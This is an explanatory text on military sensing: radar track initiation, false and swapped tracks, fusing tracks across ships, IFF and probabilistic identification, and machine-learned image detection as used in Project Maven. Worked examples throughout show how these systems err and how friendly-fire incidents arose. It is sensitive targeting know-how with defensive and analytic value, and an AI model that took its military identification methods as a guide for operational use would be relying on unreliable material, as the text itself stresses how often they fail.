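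Swapped tracks are harder to notice than extra ones. When a friendly fighter crosses the path of an unknown aircraft, both plots may fall in both gates. If the tracker assigns them the wrong way round, each track number moves to the other aircraft, along with any identity the crew had given it. The screen shows two smooth tracks with correct positions and speeds, and only the labels are wrong. Civil air traffic control largely avoids this because airliners carry transponders that transmit an identifying code. Bath points out that a military system can't expect that from a hostile aircraft and has to rely almost entirely on the positions and times of the detections.

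### Starting a track

A plot that fits no existing track may be a new aircraft or a false alarm. The tracker starts a *tentative* track from it and usually keeps this off the screen until more plots arrive. One common rule confirms a track after detections on at least three of five scans. For an aircraft that the radar detects on 70 percent of scans, the chance of passing is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

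The rule confirms a real aircraft within five scans 84 percent of the time. If a stray detection has a 0.01 probability of falling in the gate on each scan, the same calculation shows that the rule starts a false track about once in 100,000 trials.

A radar runs a great many trials, however. At its lowest threshold, the radar from the previous section produces about 26,000 false alarms an hour, and a gate of 100 cells contains a stray detection about 1 percent of the time. A tentative track that starts from a false alarm already has one stray plot, so it needs only two more in the next four scans. The chance of that is about 1 in 1,700. If every false alarm starts a tentative track, about 15 false tracks an hour reach the screen.

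The lower threshold produces a false track every four minutes, which is a nuisance, but it also raises the chance of confirming the aircraft in that example within five scans from 54 to 76 percent. Engineers can therefore let a detector pass more noise than an operator could stand to look at.

A *false track* appears on the screen with a speed and a heading, just as a real track does, because the tracker calculates them from whatever plots it has. Most false tracks soon disappear because no further plots support them, but clutter or interference that keeps producing plots can sustain one for much longer. False missile tracks were a problem for American Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003.

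The opposite error is a *late track*. If a tracker needs three plots to start a track and the antenna rotates once every 10 seconds, the track appears 20 seconds after the first plot, even when the radar detects the object on every scan. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres per second covers 6 kilometres in that time. If it comes over the horizon 28 kilometres from the ship, it arrives in about 90 seconds, and more than a fifth of that time passes before a track appears on the operator's screen.

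SYS-1 graded tracks as tentative, assumed or firm. It normally reported only firm tracks to the ship's combat system, but it also passed on tentative tracks that met criteria for a quick reaction. This produced more false tracks, but Emch and Kirkland thought the time gained against low-flying missiles was well worth it. A ship with several radars can also accumulate the detections for a track within a single turn of the antenna.

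SYS-1 also went beyond counting plots by using a sequential probability ratio test, which compares how likely the observed pattern is if it comes from a real target with how likely it is if it comes from clutter. With the figures above, each plot multiplies the odds of a real target by 0.7/0.01, or 70, and each empty scan multiplies them by 0.3/0.99, or about 0.3. Three plots and two empty scans multiply the odds by about 31,000. If clutter puts a stray detection in the gate on one scan in five, the same pattern multiplies them by only six. A fixed three-of-five rule would treat the two cases alike. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (2001) describes a later Navy tracker that also adapts to its surroundings and reveals tracks as fast as local conditions permit.

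If too many potential tracks began in one region, SYS-1 could also automatically tighten its criteria there, gradually, until the number fell to a reasonable level. This works well against rain, but a large raid would also start many tracks in one region. Strong echoes should help real aircraft pass the stricter test, but aircraft with weak echoes might appear late.

### When the plots stop

A radar that detects an aircraft on 70 percent of scans will miss it on all three scans in a row about 3 percent of the time. Low-flying aircraft can vanish for longer because the radio waves that reach them directly and those that bounce off the sea sometimes cancel out. When the radar misses an aircraft, the tracker lets the track *coast*, moving the symbol along on prediction alone, because deleting tracks at the first miss would often lose real aircraft. It deletes the track after a set number of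 misses, often about three in a row.

Suppose an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second begins a turn of 3 degrees per second just as its echo fades. Thirty seconds later it has turned 90 degrees, but its symbol is still on the old heading, about 4.4 kilometres from the aircraft. The symbol would move just as smoothly if the aircraft had crashed instead. The operator can tell that a track is coasting only if the display marks it.

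If the tracker deletes a track quickly, it may treat the aircraft as new when the radar finds it again and give it a new number. *Demonstration of AN/SYS-1* (Frekko, 1981) explains that a warship's weapon system follows targets by their track numbers, so if the tracker keeps dropping and reacquiring an aircraft, the ship keeps assigning weapons to it and cancelling them. A crew can also lose the history of an aircraft it has watched for several minutes. Reusing an old number for a different aircraft is worse, and this added to the confusion aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988.

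People may handle gaps between detections better than software does. Bath, Boswell and colleagues (2005) write in *Detection Systems Information Fusion* that operators aboard radar aircraft such as the E-2C work with infrequent measurements and can often extrapolate from what they know about a particular target. If a vehicle disappears in a city, for example, a person who has heard a radio report of a roadblock can guess which way the vehicle went, while an algorithm needs that information in mathematical form. The argument is plausible, but it rests on engineers' experience rather than a trial. It also applies best to one important target, because an operator following six aircraft has little time to think about each one.

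### Automatic tracking at sea

The Johns Hopkins engineers first tested their tracker at sea aboard the destroyer USS Somers in March and April 1973. A plot covering 27 minutes of one exercise shows 143 tracks. The tracker cut the time needed to direct a fire-control radar to a target from minutes to seconds. The test used one search radar at a time, and the engineers concluded from it that they needed to combine several radars and control false alarms better.

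SYS-1, an automatic tracking system, underwent trials aboard the USS Towers in 1978. Early runs produced too many false tracks, so the engineers changed the program until the rate was acceptable. From June to September, the ship's crew ran the system without contact with its developers, over 26 days at sea and more than 300 test flights. In one comparison, two operators tracked aircraft by hand while SYS-1 tracked them automatically. The Navy's independent test force concluded that SYS-1 was a significant improvement over manual systems.

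The test's independence makes its result considerably more credible, but the size of the improvement is harder to judge because neither Frekko nor Emch and Kirkland report how many aircraft the two operators missed or how many false tracks each method produced. The operators at the new consoles monitored the output and could still make their own entries. But by 2005, according to Bath and colleagues, automated systems processed data from many Navy sensors without human involvement, though people still made most decisions about identity.

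### Combining several ships' tracks

A ship's radar can't detect aircraft behind a mountain or below the horizon, so ships send their tracks to one another by radio. The receiving ship then has to work out which of the incoming tracks represent aircraft it is already tracking. This is the plot-matching problem again, but harder, because each ship measures from its own estimates of its position and the direction of north. A one-degree error in a ship's bearings shifts the reported position of an aircraft 100 kilometres away by about 1.7 kilometres.

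Miller and David's *Battle Group Gridlock Demonstration* (1981) describes two errors that can occur when ships' coordinates are misaligned. One aircraft may appear as several, and the ships may fire too many weapons at it, or several aircraft may appear as one, and the ships may fire too few. The Navy's remedy is to align the ships' coordinates, a process called *gridlock*. One ship serves as the reference. Each of the other ships compares its positions for aircraft that both ships are tracking with the reference ship's, calculates the shift and rotation that make the positions agree, and applies this correction to every track it exchanges.

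In the older procedure, crews updated the radar corrections every 30 to 45 minutes, or whenever they noticed a large error. The console showed an operator the corrections in use but gave no way to judge whether they were right. The correction was also too simple. When engineers compared radars at two sites near Washington, they found that the bearing error changed with the aircraft's direction, so a single rotation could not remove it.

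An automatic system for aligning ships' tracks to those of a reference ship went to sea aboard the carrier USS John F. Kennedy in 1983. Miller, Lee and colleagues report in *Battle Group Gridlock* (1990) that it kept the tracks closely aligned throughout a NATO exercise. One aircraft flying in loops still appeared in two places, because the two tracking systems lagged behind its turns by different amounts. Aligning to a reference ship also spreads any error in that ship's own position to the others, so their tracks agree with each other but are all in the wrong place.

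The Cooperative Engagement Capability, or CEC, avoids some of this by sharing measurements. Older links such as Link 11 send finished tracks, without showing how accurate the underlying data were. With CEC, each ship receives the individual radar measurements behind the other ships' tracks and combines them with its own, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. If one ship's radar loses an aircraft, measurements from another can keep the track going, so it doesn't have to coast. All the ships use the same track number for the aircraft. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article by the Johns Hopkins laboratory, reports tests near Puerto Rico in June 1994 in which ships fired at drones using radar data from other ships. The missiles came within lethal distance in almost all cases, even though the firing ship's own radars might never have detected the drone.

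Sharing also spreads mistakes. According to the same article, a rate of false tracks that one ship can tolerate is often too high for a network. If each of ten ships produces one false track an hour and shares it, every crew sees ten. CEC therefore filters tracks further before it shares them. It can also join two pieces of a track across a gap, which Bath and colleagues consider especially valuable when the crew identified the aircraft before the gap. But if the system joins the wrong pieces, every ship gets the wrong identity under the same number. An officer who calls another ship to confirm a track may then hear the same error, since both ships use the same data.

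The ships' pictures don't always match, either. In 1998 Route Fifty's *Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge* reported that software problems aboard two cruisers had delayed full production of CEC. *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* (Grant, 2002) reports that by 2001 a four-hour test had linked 11 units with 800 to 1,000 tracks, and the Navy's testers had found the shipboard system effective. It also cites modelling in which radars outside the network made the wider picture less consistent. But in its report for fiscal year 2015, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found track continuity, identification accuracy and interoperability below their goals. A year later, DOT&E asked the Navy to find out why some messages were not reaching every ship consistently.

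These faults can occur together in combat. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that investigators found Link 16, the radio network that carried shared tracks, had repeatedly dropped out beforehand. Crew members also described "spiral tracks" and replies from IFF, the radio system that identifies friendly aircraft, that did not match CEC's tracks. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the carrier group's staff first noticed trouble when its lawyer saw friendly tracks on what the ship had identified as a missile. Bad tracks were probably only part of the cause. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary blames too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup among the cruiser's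 crew and poor cohesion across the group.

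## How a track is given an identity

Radar measures where an object is and how it moves, but even a track accurate to the metre does not show whose aircraft it is. The crew or the combat system has to infer identity from other evidence, most of it indirect.

A track's identity is the side it belongs to, which is separate from its classification, the kind of object it is. Ukraine and Russia both fly the Su-27 fighter, so an operator who is certain that a track is an Su-27 still doesn't know which side it belongs to. Knowing that an aircraft is hostile doesn't establish its intent either. It may be attacking, taking photographs or defecting, and no sensor measures which. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair* (2019), its doctrine for defeating enemy aircraft and missiles, acknowledges that surveillance "cannot read the mind of the enemy commander", although it can offer clues. For example, a track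 descending towards a ship could be an aircraft attacking the ship or one approaching an airport beyond it.

### What a reply proves and what silence proves

In identification friend or foe (IFF), an interrogator near the radar transmits a coded query, and a transponder aboard the aircraft sends back a code. Some of these codes are open. Mode 3 also serves civil air traffic control, and anyone with a suitable transponder can send it. Mode 4 is encrypted and is used only to confirm friends. According to Asia Times, Mode 4 dates from the 1960s and its code changes once a day, whereas the code of its replacement, Mode 5, changes every few seconds, so an enemy has much less time to exploit a stolen one. *AJP-3.3.5*, NATO's doctrine on airspace control, now makes Mode 5 the standard for aircraft entering a theatre of operations.

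A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because a hostile one would need both the equipment and the current key. The main risk is that the system attaches the reply to the wrong track when two are close together. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The transponder may have failed, the crew may have loaded yesterday's code, or the aircraft's wing may be blocking the antenna. A neutral airliner has no military key, so it can never answer an encrypted query.

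The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile depends on the mix of friendly and hostile aircraft flying. Suppose 95 percent of friendly aircraft reply correctly and no hostile aircraft does. If 980 of 1,000 aircraft are friendly and 20 are hostile, 49 friendly aircraft and 20 hostile ones stay silent, so 71 percent of the silent aircraft are friendly. If 200 of the 1,000 are hostile and the equipment is equally reliable, only 40 friendly aircraft stay silent, so 83 percent of the silent aircraft are hostile.

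The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) explained that in combat the burden of proof had for years rested on the aircraft, and that one which failed to prove itself friendly would almost certainly be rated "hostile" and engaged. The article assumed that combat involves only friends and foes, which leaves no category for an airliner. Friendly aircraft can also fail to identify themselves. An American Patriot missile killed both crew members of a British Tornado on 22 March 2003, and European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) lists the jet's faulty IFF among the causes.

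### Routes, speed and height

A track that matches a filed flight plan is probably that flight, but a mismatch is weak evidence that it is a different one, because flights often run late. An airliner cruising at 240 metres per second and running five minutes late is 72 kilometres from its planned position.

Commanders also assign their own aircraft corridors with set heights and times. Keeping to a corridor suggests that an aircraft is friendly, because its pilot seems to know the route, but an enemy pilot may be there by chance or may be following a friendly formation home. A damaged friendly aircraft may also have to leave its corridor. *Counterair* ranks such procedures and visual recognition below electronic methods, which it considers faster and more reliable.

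Speed and height are better for ruling out identities than for confirming them. An object flying at 600 metres per second is not an airliner, but one flying at 240 metres per second and 11,000 metres could be an airliner, a bomber or a cruising fighter. Height may not be separate evidence from the transponder code. Many search radars measure only range and bearing, so the height on the screen can come from the aircraft's own transponder. In that case, the operator loses both the code and the height when the transponder fails.

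### Emissions and engine signatures

Warships and aircraft carry receivers that pick up signals from other radars. Software compares a signal's frequency, pulse length and pulse spacing with a library of known radars. A good match can identify the model of radar, and from that the few types of aircraft that carry it. But a single receiver usually gives only a bearing, so if three tracks lie in roughly that direction, software or an operator must still work out which one is transmitting. This method can't identify an aircraft whose radar is switched off.

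Engineers call recognition from the radar echo itself *non-cooperative*, because the aircraft doesn't have to answer or transmit. One method uses blade flicker, the same effect that helps a radar tell a quadcopter from a bird. Seen from near the nose, a jet engine's fan or compressor produces it at a frequency of

f = number of blades × revolutions per second.

A fan with 30 blades that turns 80 times a second produces a line in the radar spectrum 2,400 hertz from the airframe's echo. The radar has to send pulses fast enough to measure this. At 1,000 pulses a second, a line at 2,400 hertz looks the same as one at 400 hertz, which might belong to a different engine. The beam also has to stay on the aircraft longer than a search radar normally allows, and the signature fades when the airframe hides the blades.

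Another method uses very fine range resolution to record how the echo's strength varies along the aircraft. This profile changes with the viewing angle, and sometimes with what the aircraft carries under its wings, so a reference library needs many profiles for each aircraft type.

Both methods yield a classification. To turn that into an identity, the system needs a list of who flies the type, and even that may not be enough. The US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft, for example, is a modified Boeing 737 with engines from the same family as the airliner's, so an opposing crew with a perfect engine reading could still be unable to tell it from a passenger flight.

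### Civil broadcasts and false positions

Most airliners broadcast their identity and position about once a second through a system called ADS-B, and larger ships do much the same through the Automatic Identification System, or AIS. These broadcasts are meant to prevent collisions, but they are neither encrypted nor authenticated, so a receiver cannot distinguish a real broadcast from a well-made fake.

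*Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, an Airbus paper by Bodenmüller, describes how a naval combat system can use AIS broadcasts to identify ships. Ideally the system checks the broadcast against an intelligence database, but naval ships usually don't carry one. Without it, the system reads the three digits of a ship's identification number that give its country of registration, then looks up that country's allegiance in a table. This inference is fragile even when the broadcast is accurate, since many owners register their ships in Panama or Liberia regardless of where they operate. Bodenmüller also warns that AIS content is easy to spoof and that badly configured equipment causes errors.

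A missing broadcast is just as ambiguous. Smugglers and warships switch their transponders off, while many small boats never had one.

Interference with satellite navigation can make a ship or aircraft unintentionally broadcast a false position. ADS-B and AIS normally transmit the position that the vehicle's own receiver has calculated. Jamming can leave the receiver with no position, and spoofing can give it a wrong one, which the transponder then transmits. In March 2025 the United Nations agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications jointly warned that such interference was increasing. That June, AIS signals placed the oil tanker Front Eagle on land in Iran, and any warship that relied on them would have plotted it there. Two days later the tanker collided with another near the Strait of Hormuz. The United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement, so the interference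 may not have caused the collision.

Radar can check a broadcast position because it measures position without the vehicle's help. But if spoofing shifts an airliner's broadcast position by 5 kilometres, the report falls far outside a gate a few hundred metres wide, and the system may start a second track. The operator then sees the real aircraft without a civil identity and a false aircraft at the broadcast position. An ordinary transponder reply to a radar's query is more robust, since its code and pressure altitude don't depend on satellites.

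### Identity by points

A combat system has to turn this mixture of evidence into one label. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a manual for the Patriot air-defence missile, describes a points-based method. Crews entered the criteria in advance, including safe corridors, prohibited areas, a minimum safe speed, jamming and IFF replies. The software added points when a track met a friendly criterion, subtracted them when it met a hostile one, and reassessed the total every few seconds. It labelled a track with a high total a friend or assumed friend, one with a low total hostile, and one in between unknown. A valid Mode 4 reply overrode the total and made the track a "true friend", a grade that operators could revoke but not assign.

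The manual describes three sets of points, for peacetime, increased alert and war. The actual values were classified, but an invented example shows the effect of switching sets. Suppose a track shows three hostile signs and the threshold for "hostile" is −50. At −15 points each in peacetime, the signs total −45 and the track is classed as unknown. At −20 each in wartime, the same three signs total −60 and the track is classed as hostile.

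In automatic mode, Patriot could fire at tracks labelled hostile in areas under "weapons tight" rules, and also at those labelled unknown in areas under "weapons free" rules. The Army preferred automatic identification because it was faster and more consistent than operators, who could then concentrate on unusual cases. That reasoning is plausible for a crew with dozens of tracks. Three decades later, *Counterair* still urges "great caution" with autonomous identification in air defence, to prevent friendly fire.

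Intermediate grades can make a lack of evidence look like evidence. American warships in the 1980s used the grade "unknown, assumed enemy", and Bodenmüller's list has "suspect" between neutral and hostile. A rule might label as "assumed hostile" any track within 50 kilometres that has not answered IFF and matches no flight plan. Two of those three conditions are based on missing information. The rule may be sensible, because a crew can't wait indefinitely for proof, but an officer who joins the watch a minute later sees the word "hostile" and may suppose that somebody saw the aircraft do something threatening.

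### Identity by probability

NATO's approach uses probabilities instead of points. Stroscher and Schneider's *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (2000) presented a prototype they had tried with simulated and live data in a German air-defence control centre. Bodenmüller describes the same process with more sources.

1. The system converts each report into a set of likelihoods, which state how probable that report would be if the object were friendly, enemy or non-aligned.
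2. It multiplies the likelihoods from all the sources.
3. It multiplies the result by the expected mix of forces in the area and rescales it, which gives a probability for each allegiance.
4. It weighs each possible label by the cost of being wrong and recommends the one with the lowest expected cost.

Because of step 4, the system may recommend a label that isn't the most probable one. Suppose that, based on the evidence, a track has a 10 percent chance of being hostile and a 90 percent chance of being an airliner, and that the only labels are "neutral" and "hostile". The penalty is 50 units for calling an airliner hostile and 100 for calling an attacker neutral. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10 for "neutral" and 0.9 × 50 = 45 for "hostile", so the system recommends "neutral". If the alert state then rises, and the table for the new state sets the penalty for missing an attacker at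 1,000, the expected penalty for "neutral" rises to 100 while that for "hostile" stays at 45. The system now recommends "hostile", although the track is still nine times as likely to be an airliner as an attacker.

A commander might reasonably want this behaviour, but "hostile" sounds like a finding about the aircraft when it is partly a decision about risk. Stroscher and Schneider intended the system to explain its recommendations and leave the decision to the operator. It can also flag sources that contradict each other. They found its sensitivity to imprecise inputs satisfactory but published no rate of wrong identities, so we can't tell from their paper how often an operator should have overruled it.

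The basis for a track's identity is also lost when ships share the track. Bodenmüller points out that data links such as Link 16 send only the final identity, so the receiving unit cannot assess what it is based on, and recommends exchanging the likelihoods instead.

### When warning signs share a cause

Multiplying likelihoods in step 2 is valid only if the sources are independent given the track's true allegiance. Stroscher and Schneider state this assumption, and NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), the standard for the method, has a chapter on dependencies. A points system makes a similar assumption implicitly by adding the same penalty for a sign whether or not another sign already explains it.

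Take three warning signs. An aircraft doesn't answer radio calls, it is off its expected route, and it is transmitting an outdated transponder code. Suppose 5 percent of airliners show each sign. If the signs are independent, all three coincide in

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

of airliners, or about 0.01 percent. But one radio that has failed, or that the crew has tuned to the wrong frequency, can cause all three. The pilots don't hear the warnings, and they also miss the controller's instructions to change route and code. If that fault lies behind every case, the three signs coincide in 5 percent of airliners, 400 times as many.

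Suppose also that one track in 1,000 is an attacker and that attackers always show all three signs. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are attackers. If the signs are independent, about 12 airliners also show all three, so a track with all three signs has an 89 percent chance of being an attacker. If the signs share a single cause, about 5,000 airliners show all three, and the chance falls to 2 percent.

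Real cases fall somewhere between full independence and full dependence, but even a rare fault that causes all the signs at once can make them much weaker evidence of an attack. If a radio fault produces all three signs in only one airliner in 100, and the signs are otherwise independent, the chance that the track is an attacker is about 9 percent. An operator who sees three signs would need to know whether they could share a cause, and the track's label doesn't show this.

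### The same reading in two places

The expected mix of forces in step 3 is a form of context, which can improve identification a great deal. In *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, George, Banerjee and Moore (2018) imagine a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80 percent confidence, once over Kiev and once over New York. An operator might reasonably raise the Kiev figure to 90 percent and lower the New York figure to 0.01 percent. If the sensor's 80 percent assumes even odds before the report, the New York correction implies a prior belief that about one such object in 40,000 would be a Russian bomber.

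George and colleagues then worked through an invented missile attack. A sensor captures one warhead clearly, but its image of a second is too blurred to distinguish among three types, so each type gets a probability of 33 percent. Their model adds information about which types each of three fictional countries uses and which types they launch together. With the same blurred image, the probability that the second warhead is of a particular type falls to about 16 percent for one country and rises to 67 percent for another. Context has the most effect when the sensor reading is uncertain, because the model mostly leaves confident readings unchanged.

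The scenario shows how much context can change an identification, but not whether the change makes it more accurate, because the researchers made up the countries' habits. In a real operation, someone has to estimate the mix of forces, often from intelligence about what the enemy is about to do. A correct estimate lets the system recognise an attack sooner, but if the estimate is wrong, the system will tend to interpret ambiguous readings as confirming it. A crew that doesn't know the estimate was already part of the calculation may mistake each confirmation for new evidence.

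Crews can also count the same expectation twice. Suppose 1 percent of tracks in an area are normally hostile, and the evidence on one track is ten times as likely if the track is hostile as if it is not. The probability that it is hostile is then about 9 percent. If staff multiply the prior odds by ten because of an intelligence warning, the system gives about 50 percent. An operator who heard the same warning at a briefing, and who treats the system's output as independent of it, may multiply the odds by ten again and arrive at about 91 percent.

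## Machine-learned recognition turns cameras into inferring sensors

A drone's camera relays a picture, and for years people had to find everything in it by eye. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Manson, a journalist, has written a history of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have software do that work. Maven's programs draw a box around each vehicle, building or person they detect and label it. The camera works as before, but an analyst who relies on the boxes is now using an object-inferencing sensor. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government and has built Maven's detectors. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, its director uses a similar term, describing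 how running "inference" on the collected data "yields detections".

### How a detector draws a box

Engineers write a radar's detection rule from a mathematical model of noise, whereas an image detector gets its rule from examples, without anyone writing down what a truck, say, looks like. People draw boxes around objects in thousands of pictures and label them, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's boxes and labels closely match theirs. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of its AI programmes, mentions a plan to buy more than $700 million worth of labelling.

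The trained network reads a new picture as a grid of brightness values and calculates where edges, textures and shapes appear. It uses these to pick out *candidate regions*, rectangles that might contain an object. A large image can yield thousands. The network gives each region a score for every class in its training data, converts the scores into a confidence between 0 and 1, and adjusts the rectangle's edges to fit the object more closely. The software then discards regions with a confidence below a threshold, such as 0.5. As with radar, a lower threshold finds more real objects but also lets through more false detections.

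A single truck usually produces several overlapping boxes with confidence above the threshold. To remove the duplicates, the software keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes any other that overlaps it too much, a step called *non-maximum suppression*. It measures the overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of 40 by 40 pixels, one 10 pixels to the right of the other, share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so their overlap is 0.6. If the limit is 0.5, the software deletes the box with the lower confidence.

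That is correct if both boxes surround the same truck. But two trucks parked close together at an angle to the camera can produce boxes with the same overlap, so the analyst sees one truck instead of two. The effect resembles masking in radar, where a strong echo hides a weaker one beside it.

The analyst may receive the picture with the surviving boxes drawn on it, or only a list of labels, confidences, coordinates and times. A careful analyst can still notice the second truck in the picture, but the list doesn't include it.

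### An object that belongs to none of the classes

Many networks convert scores into confidences with a formula called *softmax*:

confidence in a class = e^(score of that class) / sum of e^(score) over all classes.

Suppose the classes are truck, tank and artillery piece, and a region of the image scores 4, 2 and 1 for them. Raising e to each score gives about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by that total gives confidences of about 84, 11 and 4 percent.

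Now suppose the object is a combine harvester. The formula always divides 100 percent among the classes it has, so it can't output "none of these". The 84 percent means only that the region looks more like a truck than a tank or a gun.

The formula also doesn't measure how good the best match is. Scores of −6, −8 and −9 give the same 84, 11 and 4 percent, because only the differences between scores affect the result. A region that fits all three classes badly can look just as certain as one that fits "truck" well.

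Designers have two common remedies. One is to add a class for background. If background scores 3 in the first example, confidence in "truck" falls to 64 percent and background gets 24 percent. The other is to treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so that a score of 4 becomes 98 percent and a score of −6 becomes 0.2 percent. Both help, but the network can still give a high truck score to a harvester, which has wheels and a cab and is roughly the size of a truck. If the training pictures contained no harvesters, nothing in training lowered that score.

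### Why a confidence need not be a frequency

A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right at every level of confidence. About 84 of every 100 boxes it marks "truck, 84%" then contain trucks, which is how an analyst will naturally read the score. Training doesn't guarantee calibration. It often rewards a network for raising the correct label's score even after the network already picks that label, so many networks end up overconfident. If only 60 of 100 boxes marked 84 percent contain trucks, the display is misleading, though the detector may still be useful.

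A simple correction divides all the scores by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing 4, 2 and 1 by two gives confidences of 63, 23 and 14 percent. Engineers choose the divisor that brings the confidences closest to how often the detector is right on a set of labelled pictures kept out of training. The order of the classes stays the same, so the detector recognises objects no better. Its confidences become more accurate, but only for pictures like those in the set.

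How often a detector's labels are correct also depends on the mix of objects it sees, as it does for an aircraft that doesn't answer IFF. If a detector marks 90 percent of missile launchers and wrongly marks 1 percent of ordinary trucks as launchers, about 99 percent of its "launcher" boxes are correct in a test with equal numbers of each. On a road where one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher and the rest are ordinary trucks, only about 8 percent are correct.

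Planners sometimes count on the same effect to help them. Bateman and Manson discuss a war in the Western Pacific in which civilian ships might have had time to leave a stretch of sea. Nearly everything afloat there would then be hostile, so a detector that finds a vessel without identifying it might be good enough. The argument depends on the civilians having left, which the detector can't confirm.

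### Snow, sea spray and missing turrets

A detector works best on pictures that resemble its training data. Engineers call a difference between the training pictures and the pictures in use *distribution shift*. Suchman writes in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that the early Maven algorithms learned from thousands of hours of drone video from the Middle East, but needed more work because of differences in the area where they were first tried.

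Ukraine was a much larger shift. Bateman and Manson recount that when Russia invaded in February 2022, the models had not been adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. American staff gathered more satellite pictures and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The algorithms also struggled with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A person easily recognizes a tank without a turret as a wrecked tank, but a network may have learned to rely on the turret. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the team reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

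The clearest published measurement of a shift also concerns snow. According to Bloomberg figures relayed by Nordot, Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. If both figures come from comparable tests, snow raised the share of missed tanks from about 40 to 70 percent, and operators would have seen fewer tanks marked on the screen.

Even ordinary weather can make automated recognition less reliable. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven, reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. This good outcome depended on the soldiers still looking at enough pictures to notice the problem.

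A change of camera can have the same effect. Developers tried to put Maven's algorithms on small drone boats to recognise Chinese ships, but spray on the lens sometimes made the software lose a vessel it was following, Manson explained in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026).

Small objects are difficult to recognise in any weather. A tank 7 metres long spans 14 pixels in a satellite picture with half-metre pixels. Many networks first condense the picture by a factor of eight, which leaves less than two cells for the tank's length, and a tree can cover one of them. Rare objects are difficult because few pictures of them exist to learn from. Suchman quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief, who said in 2017 that traffic is easy for machine learning because it happens every day, whereas terrorism is "very rare".

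### When the surroundings give the answer

A network learns whatever separates the classes in its training pictures, which may not be the object itself. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, presents the case of a fishing boat seen from a submarine. The boat carries a harpoon, which raises the classifier's confidence that the boat is military, and neither "military" nor "civilian" scores high enough to determine its class. The harpoon is real, but its association with warships is wrong for this boat.

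Radar images are a well-known example of the same fault. Synthetic-aperture radar combines echoes collected along a flight path into a picture of the ground. The standard test for recognising vehicles in such pictures is MSTAR, a US military collection from the 1990s with ten vehicle types. Networks routinely score above 99 percent on it, but its usual training and test pictures show mostly the same vehicles in the same places, from viewing angles two degrees apart. When researchers removed the vehicles from the pictures, a network could still identify the vehicle type from the surrounding ground far more often than chance. A high score on MSTAR is therefore poor evidence of how well a network would recognise other vehicles in other places.

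Results for ordinary aerial photographs are lower and probably more realistic. On DOTA, a widely used collection with 15 classes such as ships, planes and small vehicles, the best detectors had passed 80 percent *mean average precision* by 2023. This measure combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right, over all thresholds and classes. But DOTA's objects are mostly in plain view, and nobody in the pictures is trying to avoid detection.

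In war, people try to make detectors fail. If a detector draws a "tank" box around an inflatable decoy, the label is wrong, although the image does contain the shape of a tank. Camouflage hides a real object by breaking up its outline or matching the background. Researchers have also designed patterns that make a detector miss or mislabel an object any person would recognise, but these tend to work less reliably outdoors than in a laboratory, where distance, angle and light stay fixed. Checking with a second kind of sensor makes deception harder, since a decoy that looks like a tank in an ordinary image may appear cold in a thermal one.

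### Mistakes that repeat

A radar tracker's three-of-five rule works because random noise rarely repeats in the same place. But if a shed resembles a truck from above, recognition software will probably label it a truck in frame after frame, and the same rule would confirm the false detection. More frames from the same angle add little, but a view from another side may show whether the object is a truck.

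Radar has persistent errors too, such as echoes from a hill, but engineers understand their causes and can calculate the rate of false alarms from thermal noise in advance. No one can calculate in advance how often a network will label a shed as a truck, so developers have to count its mistakes on test pictures. The error rate they measure may not hold in a country where sheds look different.

Image detectors can also be inconsistent from one frame to the next. The first Maven algorithms, deployed in Somalia, assessed each video frame separately, so the boxes flickered on and off. If a detector finds a vehicle in 70 percent of frames and the video runs at 30 frames a second, the box is missing from nine frames every second. Hendrix was told that the operators found the flicker distracting and soon stopped using the software. A tracker can keep the box on screen during the gaps, but this carries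 the same risk as a coasting radar track.

### Maven's accuracy and the human comparison

Early reports of Maven's accuracy seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, puts accuracy at about 80 percent for recognising people, vehicles and types of building in drone video a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the detections in Somalia were wrong, even after the operators had begun to find the software useful.

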